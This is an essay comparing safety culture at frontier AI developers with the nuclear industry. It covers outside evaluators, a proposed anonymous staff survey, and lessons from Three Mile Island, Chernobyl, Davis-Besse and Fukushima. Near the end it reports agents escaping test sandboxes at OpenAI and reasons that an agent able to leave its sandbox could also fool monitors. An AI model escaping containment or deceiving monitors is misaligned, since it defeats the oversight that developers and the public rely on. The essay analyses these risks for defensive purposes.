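The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to asking for the missing measurement. Its chapter on safety and security, in the final text of July 2025, includes a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture. The measure lists seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
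- Staff can communicate openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Staff who assess and reduce these risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
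- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Only the fourth indicator relies on a survey. Because the Code offers the indicators as examples, a company could argue that it meets the measure without surveying anyone. The Code also doesn't specify who should run the survey, how many people must answer or what share of them should be comfortable raising concerns. If 60 percent are, the company and its critics could disagree about whether that is a success.

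The survey that the Code describes would mainly measure employee voice. It would not show whether staff think the company follows its own rules. An engineer who understands the framework and knows where to report a breach would count as a good result on at least two of the three points, even if they had watched managers waive the same launch test three times.

By April 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code, according to the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk culture measure. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. A signature is weak evidence of a good culture, since Mistral signed and got an F for governance in the AI Safety Index. No signatory is known to have published results from the kind of staff survey the Code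 describes, and the Code doesn't require them to.

### What outsiders learn from access

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has had more access to frontier developers than most outsiders. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment, which covered the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. METR has since published several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

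METR read Anthropic's internal Risk Report from August, which contained material missing from the public version, and published its review on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

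Seeing the internal report therefore changed the reviewers' opinion of how well a safeguard works in practice, which matters to safety culture. However, their only source was that report, which Anthropic had written. They could tell that the published account was more favorable than the internal one, but not whether the internal one was complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although METR made some minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

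METR saw much more for a second review, published on November 5. Anthropic gave it extensive internal data, and METR also interviewed staff for the wider study, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Without the review, the public would probably not have known about this disagreement over how to apply a safety rule. The interviews were about how much AI was speeding up research, so they don't show whether researchers trusted the rules. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

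Since October 2026, outsiders have also been able to watch daily work at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

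People who spend months in an office may notice things that a questionnaire misses, as the researcher who worked at the grain company did. But METR's job is to assess risks from AI models, and staff know that these colleagues publish reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares. It still chooses the evaluators, which experts see as a threat to their independence, according to Reuters. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be the most direct way for an evaluator to ask about safety rules.

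What staff say in such interviews could be difficult to publish, as OpenAI's terms for outside assessors show. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

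This is a sensible way to handle technical facts, since one engineer may be wrong about how a system works, but a bad way to handle opinions. Apollo might find records showing that a team had skipped a test, but it could hardly establish from them that the team thought the test was pointless. To publish that opinion, it would need confirmation from the company whose rules the team was criticising.

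### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its employees' expectations of AI with the American public's. Among the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers reported using its Claude models in 60 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive as a result.

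According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR, an outside organization, the list of questions from an internal survey on model use and details of how it had followed up with participants.

So a frontier developer can survey its staff, publish some of the results and let an outsider inspect the questions. But none of these results shows what staff think of the safety rules. They also don't prove that staff would answer questions about the rules candidly, because reporting a skipped test is more likely to annoy a manager than making an optimistic forecast about AI.

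### A survey that would answer the question

A university research group would be a good choice to run the survey, with an ethics board's approval and funding that the companies don't control. Staff have reasons to be careful with a survey run by their employer, and one run by an advocacy group would attract too many critics. Each company would give the researchers a full list of the employees and contractors who build, test, secure or release its models, and would let those people answer during working hours. The survey needs a high response rate to be useful, and a full list lets the researchers calculate that rate and send reminders, which they can't do if the survey is open to anyone.

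Seven questions would cover most of what is missing:

| Question or statement | What the answers would show |
|---|---|
| In the past six months, have you seen a required safety test or review skipped, shortened or waived to meet a deadline? | Whether production pressure changes what people do |
| The last time you knew of a waiver, did anyone tell you the reason? | Whether staff have to guess at leaders' motives |
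| My managers would delay a launch to finish a required safety test. | The perceived priority of safety |
| Some of our safety rules exist mainly for show. | Rule cynicism |
| I have to follow at least one safety rule that doesn't make anything safer. | Safety clutter |
| If I reported a skipped test, somebody with the power to act would look into it. | Whether speaking up seems useless |
| I could object to a launch without harming my career here. | Whether speaking up seems risky |

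The first two questions should offer the answers "yes", "no" and "I'm not in a position to know", because many engineers never see a launch decision. If 10 percent of staff have seen a skipped test and 80 percent are in no position to know, half of the 20 percent who could have seen one did. The other five questions can use a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey shouldn't ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, since the answers would measure fear of the technology. The researchers should first test the questions on a few employees to find out whether they mean the same thing by "waived".

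Anonymity is the hardest part of surveying staff, especially at companies that monitor their own systems for insider threats. Staff should be able to answer on a personal phone. The researchers can give each person a one-time link and store the record of who has answered separately from the answers, so they can send reminders without knowing what anyone wrote. They should ask for very little background information, because job type, office and seniority together may identify someone. The company should agree in writing never to request individual answers.

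Surveys often protect small teams by withholding results for groups with fewer than, say, ten answers, but this fails if somebody can work out the missing result by subtraction. Suppose 32 people in a safety department answer, 26 of them in two large teams and six in a small team that tests models for dangerous abilities. If the report shows that nine people in the department said they had seen a skipped test, and that four of them are in the large teams, then the other five must be in the small team. To prevent this, the researchers would have to merge the small team with another one or withhold a second team's results too. They should also avoid exact figures when a group is unanimous, since a manager who reads that all ten members of a team distrust their manager knows how each of them answered.

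The most sensitive question could use a method called randomised response, in which chance gives everyone an excuse for their answer. Each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it. But on average a quarter of all answers are "yes" by chance alone, and half of all answers are truthful, so the researchers can still estimate the true share:

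true share = 2 × (share who said yes − 0.25)

If 40 percent say yes, the estimate is 30 percent. The method reduces precision. With 400 answers, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is tolerable for a whole company. With a team of 12, it would be more than 50 points, so the method is useless for comparing teams.

The researchers should publish the questions, the dates, the response rate and the number of people who gave each answer, for the whole company and for broad groups such as research, product and security. They should share each team's results only with that team and the board. It is better not to calculate a single overall score, because it would be easy to turn into a target. The researchers should keep the written comments to themselves and can publish a summary, because colleagues may recognise each other's style. The company could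 see the report in advance and reply to it, but not veto it. There should be very little to redact, since none of the questions is about how a model works.

The survey should run twice a year, in weeks the researchers choose at random, so that managers can't schedule it for a quiet month. Evaluators who already work inside a company could then compare the answers with its records. Fifty people may have seen the same skipped test, so the share of staff who report seeing one doesn't show how many tests were skipped. But if a third of staff report seeing one and the company's records contain no waivers, either staff are counting approved changes as violations or managers are waiving tests without recording it. The evaluators could find out which by asking for the test results from the last few launches.

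## What did nuclear power learn about safety culture?

Nuclear power learned about safety culture mainly from accidents and near misses, and the industry or its regulators set up something new after each one. In the United States, outsiders now spend weeks inside a nuclear plant, watch its staff at work and grade it, which AI developers are only beginning to try. American nuclear plants run far more reliably than they did in the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much of that improvement came from culture, because engineering, regulation and financial incentives changed at the same time.

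### What the operators at Three Mile Island could not see

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

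A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was rising even as the system lost water. They had been trained to worry about overfilling, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the core melted, although very little radiation escaped the building.

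The hot pipe downstream of the valve was another clue, but the operators were used to it because a small leak had kept it hot for weeks. Barkett and colleagues think the plant's staff had turned years of improvised workarounds into standard practice, an example of the normalization of deviance.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny, and it published its report that October. The commission agreed that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. But it put much of the blame on their training, their confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and above all on a belief in the industry and at the regulator that the plants were already safe enough.

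The commission had good evidence for this. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators had also cut back the emergency water, but they found the open valve in time, and the reactor had been running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island, much as United's never reached TWA.

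The commission's first recommendation was that the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO is a nonprofit that the power companies fund and govern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, checks whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO compares the plants with standards that often go further. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 with a chapter by INPO, says that every company licensed to run a US nuclear plant has always been a member.

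The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. An INPO inspection team then had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks reviewing its findings. INPO discouraged its inspectors from merely checking off requirements and did not write its reports as checklists.

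INPO now alternates full peer reviews with smaller visits, so a plant hosts one or the other about every two years. The inspectors watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies and try to be present when the plant shuts down for refuelling or restarts. They examine safety culture throughout and discuss it with the company's chief executive at the end.

Between visits, INPO follows each plant's data. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes how the Oconee plant in South Carolina can compare its three reactors with one another, while the company's head office compares its plants with the whole industry. When INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes an "area for improvement". The company has to say how it will respond, and INPO checks whether it did so.

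INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

### Why chief executives return INPO's calls

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants that got a 1, the top grade. A former head of nuclear operations at one utility compared being named to winning an Academy Award.

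Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) that he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about its coal-fired units. He also said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

Embarrassment is only part of the explanation. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of American nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at one company would ruin them all. Federal insurance law does make reactor owners share some of the cost of an accident. If the cost exceeds the $500 million of private liability cover that each large plant must hold, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore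 owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Plant owners must also hold at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage to their own site. They buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies jointly own. The insurer sees INPO's assessments and charges the best plants less. In 2011 it also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried to prove equivalence.

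The rest of INPO's influence over plant operators comes from the regulator, the NRC, as the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the operating company did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case gave INPO its reputation for toughness, but more than two years of its private criticism had achieved less than the NRC's shutdown order.

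Greenpeace objects that INPO has no public transparency, and outsiders can't see its grades. INPO replies that staff speak frankly to its inspectors because the reports stay private. It does make sure the NRC learns of breaches of federal rules. Devanney, who thinks excessive caution has made nuclear power too expensive, calls INPO a monopoly that is "obsessed" with paperwork and never weighs safety against cost. By Devanney's account, a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

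INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, which probably makes its criticism easier to trust. The American Petroleum Institute (API) was both the oil industry's main standard-setter and its chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that API's safety standards had become easy for almost any operator to meet.

### How the blame for Chernobyl moved

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. They ran reactor 4 at very low power with most of its control rods pulled out. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

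The Soviet delegation explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the delegation argued that the reactor's design had drawbacks, but that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned them into a disaster. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) largely adopted this view in its first report a month later. The explanation also suited nuclear companies elsewhere, because their reactors had a different design and they presumably believed their operators were better.

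Before the Vienna meeting began, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported the design flaws, along with an international safety analyst's view that the accident "certainly was human error".

INSAG changed its emphasis in a second report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction as the rods went in, so pressing the emergency button with most of the rods out made things worse. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983 and had not corrected it. INSAG also withdrew some of its accusations. The first report had treated running the reactor below 700 megawatts as a violation, but the plant's rules contained no such limit.

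*Chernobyl*, a review by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, makes a similar point about the operators. They put the reactor in an extremely dangerous state, but several of the principles they needed had never been written down, and nobody had told them how much safety depended on keeping enough control rods in the core. By this time, INSAG thought that designers, manufacturers, ministries and regulators had all lacked a safety culture.

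The second report did not clear the operators, and INSAG stood by its general conclusions. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the new report still contained technical errors. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the reactor's design, but the official account had also shifted much of the blame there.

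A diagnosis that covers every organisation in a country's nuclear industry is hard to act on. The most urgent repairs after Chernobyl were physical changes to the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of that type. The accident also led to the founding in 1989 of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international version of INPO that runs peer reviews worldwide. INPO operates one of its four regional centres.

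### Millstone and the staff who raised concerns

George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found in 1992 that the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was violating its licence during refuelling. Staff moved all of the hot fuel into the storage pool at once, and sooner than the rules allowed, which saved time. Galatis spent years trying to get managers to deal with it, and in 1995 he petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff had also known about the practice and let it continue.

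TIME put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut. The NRC then found that the company had a wider problem of mistreating staff who raised safety concerns and not welcoming dissent. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling such concerns and to hire an independent overseer, subject to the NRC's approval, to check that the plan worked. The overseer's consultants interviewed and surveyed staff, and reported to both the NRC and the company. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but Millstone 1 never restarted.

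The order was unusual because it treated fear among staff as a safety problem in its own right. It required the company to show that employees besides Galatis were willing to speak up, that managers dealt with what they said, and that anyone who retaliated faced consequences.

The NRC calls the goal a safety-conscious work environment, one in which staff feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. It set out this expectation for the whole industry in a 1996 policy statement. A binding rule prohibits retaliation, but the NRC only expects plants to maintain the wider environment, because inspectors can't prove that staff feel free to raise concerns. Many plants also have an employee concerns programme, a small office outside the normal chain of command where staff can take a problem if they don't trust their supervisor to handle it.

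The regulator's own staff need the same protection, and the NRC gives them three ways to raise a disagreement. An employee can talk informally to any manager, formally refuse to agree with a document, or file a "differing professional opinion", which triggers a high-level review. After either formal process, the employee can ask the agency to publish the records.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

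In 2001, after some plants had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid, the NRC asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the refuelling planned for the spring. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

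In March, workers repairing one of the tubes felt it move. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep through the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water, and it wasn't designed to do that. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and the emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

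The acid had been corroding the plant for years, yet all the NRC's performance indicators for Davis-Besse were green, the best category. The company's investigation later found that managers had put production first and done the minimum that the rules required. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman disputed this conclusion. Both findings concern production pressure, and the second suggests that it can affect regulators as well as companies.

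INPO had not prevented the near miss either, as Greenpeace points out. In 2004 it published a guide for the industry, INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. The NRC changed its inspections so that they would notice weak safety culture earlier, and today its response grows as a plant's performance declines:

| Plant's performance | What the NRC does about safety culture |
|---|---|
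| Normal | Notes whether culture contributed to each inspection finding, and may ask for a self-assessment if the same theme persists for 18 months |
| Declining | Checks that the company considered culture when it analysed the causes of its problems |
| Degraded | May ask for an independent assessment if the company missed a cultural cause |
| Repeated or multiple serious problems | Expects an outside assessment and also carries out its own |

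No rule requires a plant to assess its safety culture routinely, although companies do so voluntarily. The tougher steps begin only after performance has visibly declined, which is an obvious gap. Davis-Besse would have been in the top row until the day the tube moved. Under the current rules, an inspector might have caught the problem sooner by noticing the same theme in several minor findings, but only if there had been such findings.

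### Fukushima and a regulator that was too close

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami of about 15 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of roughly 6 metres. The water flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. It asked outside experts to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. It gave the regulator the figure only four days before the tsunami in March 2011.

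In July 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. When the regulators decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, they asked the companies to write the justification. The regulators also knew about extra protections that American plants had added after the terrorist attacks of 2001, but never required them in Japan.

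In the English version of the report, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed habits of Japanese society such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics thought this excused individuals too easily, and the example of the Onagawa plant supports them. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and its owner, Tohoku Electric, had the same regulator and national culture. But the company had built the plant nearly 15 metres above sea level, partly because an engineer insisted on it in the 1960s, and its reactors shut down safely. One engineer's stubbornness may reflect luck as much as company culture, but it shows that Japanese companies could make a different choice.

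Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency in 2012 with a new regulator outside the industry ministry, and the power companies founded an institute similar to INPO.

### The traits of a healthy safety culture

The NRC published its policy statement on safety culture in June 2011. It had been in preparation since well before Fukushima. It lists nine traits:

- Leaders show a commitment to safety in what they decide and do.
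- Staff identify problems promptly, evaluate them fully and correct them in proportion to their importance.
- Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
- The way people plan and control work keeps it safe.
- People look for ways to learn about safety and apply them.
- Staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.
- Communication keeps a focus on safety.
- Trust and respect run through the organisation.
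- People have a questioning attitude, which means that they avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions that might lead to error.

The NRC, INPO and others later added a tenth trait, that decisions affecting safety should be systematic, rigorous and thorough. Under the policy, organisations should emphasise safety over competing goals, which is close to the "overriding priority" in the 1991 definition.

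Most of these traits are hard to disagree with, and a company could publicly endorse them without changing anything. A questioning attitude is easier to recognise in practice, and two plants with reactors from the same manufacturer show the difference.

In late 2000 and early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee nuclear plant noticed a few white deposits, about the size of popcorn, on a clean reactor lid. They asked where the boric acid had come from instead of just wiping it off. When they examined the tubes, they found the cracks that led to the NRC's request for inspections.

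At Davis-Besse, boric acid was heaped on the reactor lid, some of it red with rust. Rust and acid also clogged the filters in the plant's radiation monitors, so staff changed them every day or two when once a month should have been enough. Staff also had to clean the air coolers repeatedly. Each job solved the immediate problem, but nobody traced the rust back to the steel it came from. Managers had also kept postponing work to cut larger openings that would have let inspectors see the whole lid. A questioning attitude therefore requires money and access to the equipment as well as curiosity.

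### From a small report to a closed case

US plants deal with problems like these through a corrective action programme, a single system that records anything wrong at the plant and tracks it until someone fixes it. Federal rules require plants to identify and correct conditions that affect the quality of safety equipment and, for significant ones, to find the cause and prevent a repeat. Most plants also record problems far less serious than those the rules cover, and collect thousands of reports a year.

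Suppose a maintenance worker sees a thin white crust on a valve. The worker files a short report that day, without needing a supervisor's permission. A senior operator reads it during the same shift, decides whether the valve can still do its job, and checks whether the plant has to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the valve might fail when needed, the plant may have to repair it within hours or shut down.

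The next morning, a committee of managers from several departments grades the report by importance and assigns it an owner and a deadline. The grade determines how much investigation follows. For a minor leak, a mechanic may only need to tighten a fitting. A leak on an important safety system calls for an analysis of the probable cause. If it is the third such leak this year, the committee can order a full investigation, which might trace all three to a bad batch of seals or a rushed repair procedure.

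The owner then carries out the repair and any wider changes, such as replacing the same seals elsewhere. Before the report is closed, somebody checks that the work was done and that it dealt with the cause. For important cases, staff check again some months later to see whether the problem has come back. Analysts also search closed reports for patterns, because ten crusted valves in the same building may matter much more than one. Good programmes tell the worker what happened, which makes them more likely to report again.

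Davis-Besse had a programme like this, and staff used it in 2000 to report boric acid on the reactor lid. The plant treated the reports as routine and closed them without removing all the acid or finding its source. Such a programme can't work if the people who grade the reports don't want to hear bad news or are too busy. A flood of trivial reports makes this worse, since the committee may give a crusted valve the same few seconds as a burnt-out light bulb.

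### How much of the better record is due to culture

In the year after Three Mile Island, US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. According to Claims Journal, by 2010 they had stayed above 90 percent for three years, and the median plant was above 93 percent at the end of 2024. INPO also reports fewer unplanned shutdowns and near-record lows in radiation doses and workplace accidents. Progress has slowed recently. The industry wants to halve serious operating events from their 2021 level, which INPO admits is "proving to be challenging", and emergency shutdowns increased for a time in late 2023 and early 2024.

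Running time is an imperfect measure of safety because a plant can run more by postponing inspections, as Davis-Besse did. But a plant that rarely breaks down puts less strain on its safety systems.

The absence of another American meltdown since 1979 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as was the space shuttle's record before Challenger. US reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. If the risk of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, the chance of seeing none would be about 64 percent. At five times that risk, or 1 in 2,000, the chance would still be around 10 percent.

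Several other things improved at the same time as culture. The plants got better control rooms, instruments and backup equipment. Trainee operators now typically spend at least 200 hours in a simulator, and licensed operators at least 40 hours a year. Some of the worst plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the average without making any other plant safer. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits company culture, INPO, a strong regulator and a shift towards rules based on risk. It does not say how much each one contributed.

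Financial incentives may have helped too. From the late 1990s, power companies sold about half of the country's reactors to firms that earned more if their plants ran more. In a 2014 study, the economist Catherine Hausman compared the plants before and after these sales. She found that safety had not deteriorated and had improved on some measures, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Commercial pressure doesn't always work against safety, at least where an unsafe plant soon has to stop running.

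The US Navy's record is more striking, but it is hard to explain for the same reason. The Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years between 1915 and 1963, when the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. It then created a safety programme called SUBSAFE and has never lost a submarine certified under it. As part of SUBSAFE, the Navy asks crews and engineers for "chronic uneasiness", but it also certifies designs, materials and welds, and managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical authority has approved. It is therefore unclear how well the uneasiness would have worked without these controls.

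Safety culture probably helped most by getting known problems fixed in time. Before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima, someone had already seen the fault or calculated the danger, but the organisation did not act. Better engineering was available in each case but was adopted late. These accidents are a selective sample, as are Challenger and the 737 MAX. However, Millstone and Davis-Besse show the same pattern, and neither was a disaster.

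If this is right, assigning a percentage to culture makes little sense. A culture that welcomes warnings is of little use to a company without engineers who can act on them, and that culture seems to weaken when no regulator or insurer makes inaction expensive.

### The dispute over faster licensing

The United States is now trying to license reactors much faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to update its mission so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An executive order in May 2025 directed the agency to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

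Supporters of nuclear power argue that delays in licensing reactors also harm people, because coal and gas power stations go on polluting the air in the meantime. Devanney complains that INPO's chief executive gave Congress 36 pages of testimony in 2019 without mentioning cost or the harm from other sources of electricity. This is a fair criticism of treating safety as the only goal, though INPO could answer that elected politicians should weigh nuclear power against coal.

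Opponents worry that a deadline will put pressure on the regulator. NRC staff who find a problem shortly before the deadline will know that a delay would miss a presidential target, and Davis-Besse suggests that the agency can give in to much milder pressure. However, a deadline need not weaken a review, because the NRC can meet it by refusing a poor application. The danger depends on whether staff believe they can recommend a refusal without harming their careers.

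New companies are a separate problem. INPO's peer pressure developed among a small number of power companies that had lived through Three Mile Island and expected to own their plants for decades. Some of the firms now designing reactors have never operated one, and their investors want results soon. INPO has planned since 2023 to recruit them, but Devanney thinks the large utilities that control it have little interest in welcoming competitors. The NRC's safety culture policy already covers licence applicants, so the agency can ask about their culture before they have a reactor to inspect.

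The NRC's inspector general has surveyed the agency's staff about safety culture since 1998, and now does so every three years. Comparing answers from before and after the 2025 order would be an easy way to find out whether the staff who review reactors still feel free to say no.

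## How far does the comparison with nuclear power hold?

The comparison holds well for how a company deals with warnings and human error, but poorly for quantifying the risk of catastrophe. An AI developer could immediately start recording every small fault and tracing its cause, as nuclear plants do. It could not copy a plant's safety limits, because nobody knows how to calculate them for an AI model. Licensing, and peer review with consequences, depend on outside bodies that a company can't create alone.

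### Robinson's argument

David Robinson made the best-known recent version of the comparison in his essay explaining his resignation from OpenAI. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his call for AI developers to operate like "nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several backup safeguards and plenty of time for planning. Robinson assumes that good people will sometimes make mistakes.

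In his NPR interview, Robinson gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The passengers are still safe, because fail-safes stop one person's error from becoming a crash. He said that AI developers don't yet have such fail-safes. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that they have far less redundancy than a nuclear plant, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

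Redundancy greatly improves safety when the layers fail independently. Suppose a mechanic makes a dangerous mistake on one job in 1,000, and an inspector misses one mistake in 20. Then one job in 20,000 leaves the hangar with a fault. A second inspector, just as careful, would reduce that to one in 400,000.

Layered safeguards are much less reliable if one cause can defeat several at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima when it flooded the backup generators and the electrical equipment. A capable AI agent could be such a cause, since an agent skilled enough to leave its sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which stops 95 percent of escape attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 8,000 succeeds. If an agent that beats one safeguard then has an even chance of beating each of the other two, one attempt in 80 succeeds.

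Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations for multiplying small probabilities in this way and then ignoring the result. They would rather remove the hazard from the design. For a cybersecurity test, that could mean using computers with no physical connection to the internet.

OpenAI already accepts the principle of redundancy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, describes borrowing layered defences from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, so that an incident would happen only if every layer failed. The disagreement is over how well the company applies the principle. In July 2026 its monitoring did not cover the tests from which its agents escaped, so one layer was missing. In September the automatic stop failed, and the backup, a person stopping the run by hand, came hours late.

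Robinson thinks the missing knowledge exists elsewhere. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that "AI companies don't know how" but "other people do". But Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also asked for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Nuclear engineers can't supply that science, so even Robinson thinks their expertise covers only part of the problem.

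Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, is slightly misleading, because Robinson wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. But the industries he admires developed their cultures under regulators that could shut them down, so it is unclear how much of that culture a company could have without such a regulator. He seemed to allow for this on NPR, where he said that government could make redundancy an expectation.

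### What researchers propose to borrow

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature is about the early atomic age, military strategy and international agreements. A newer group of works deals with safety regulation inside a country, which is closer to Robinson's subject. Its main proposals are:

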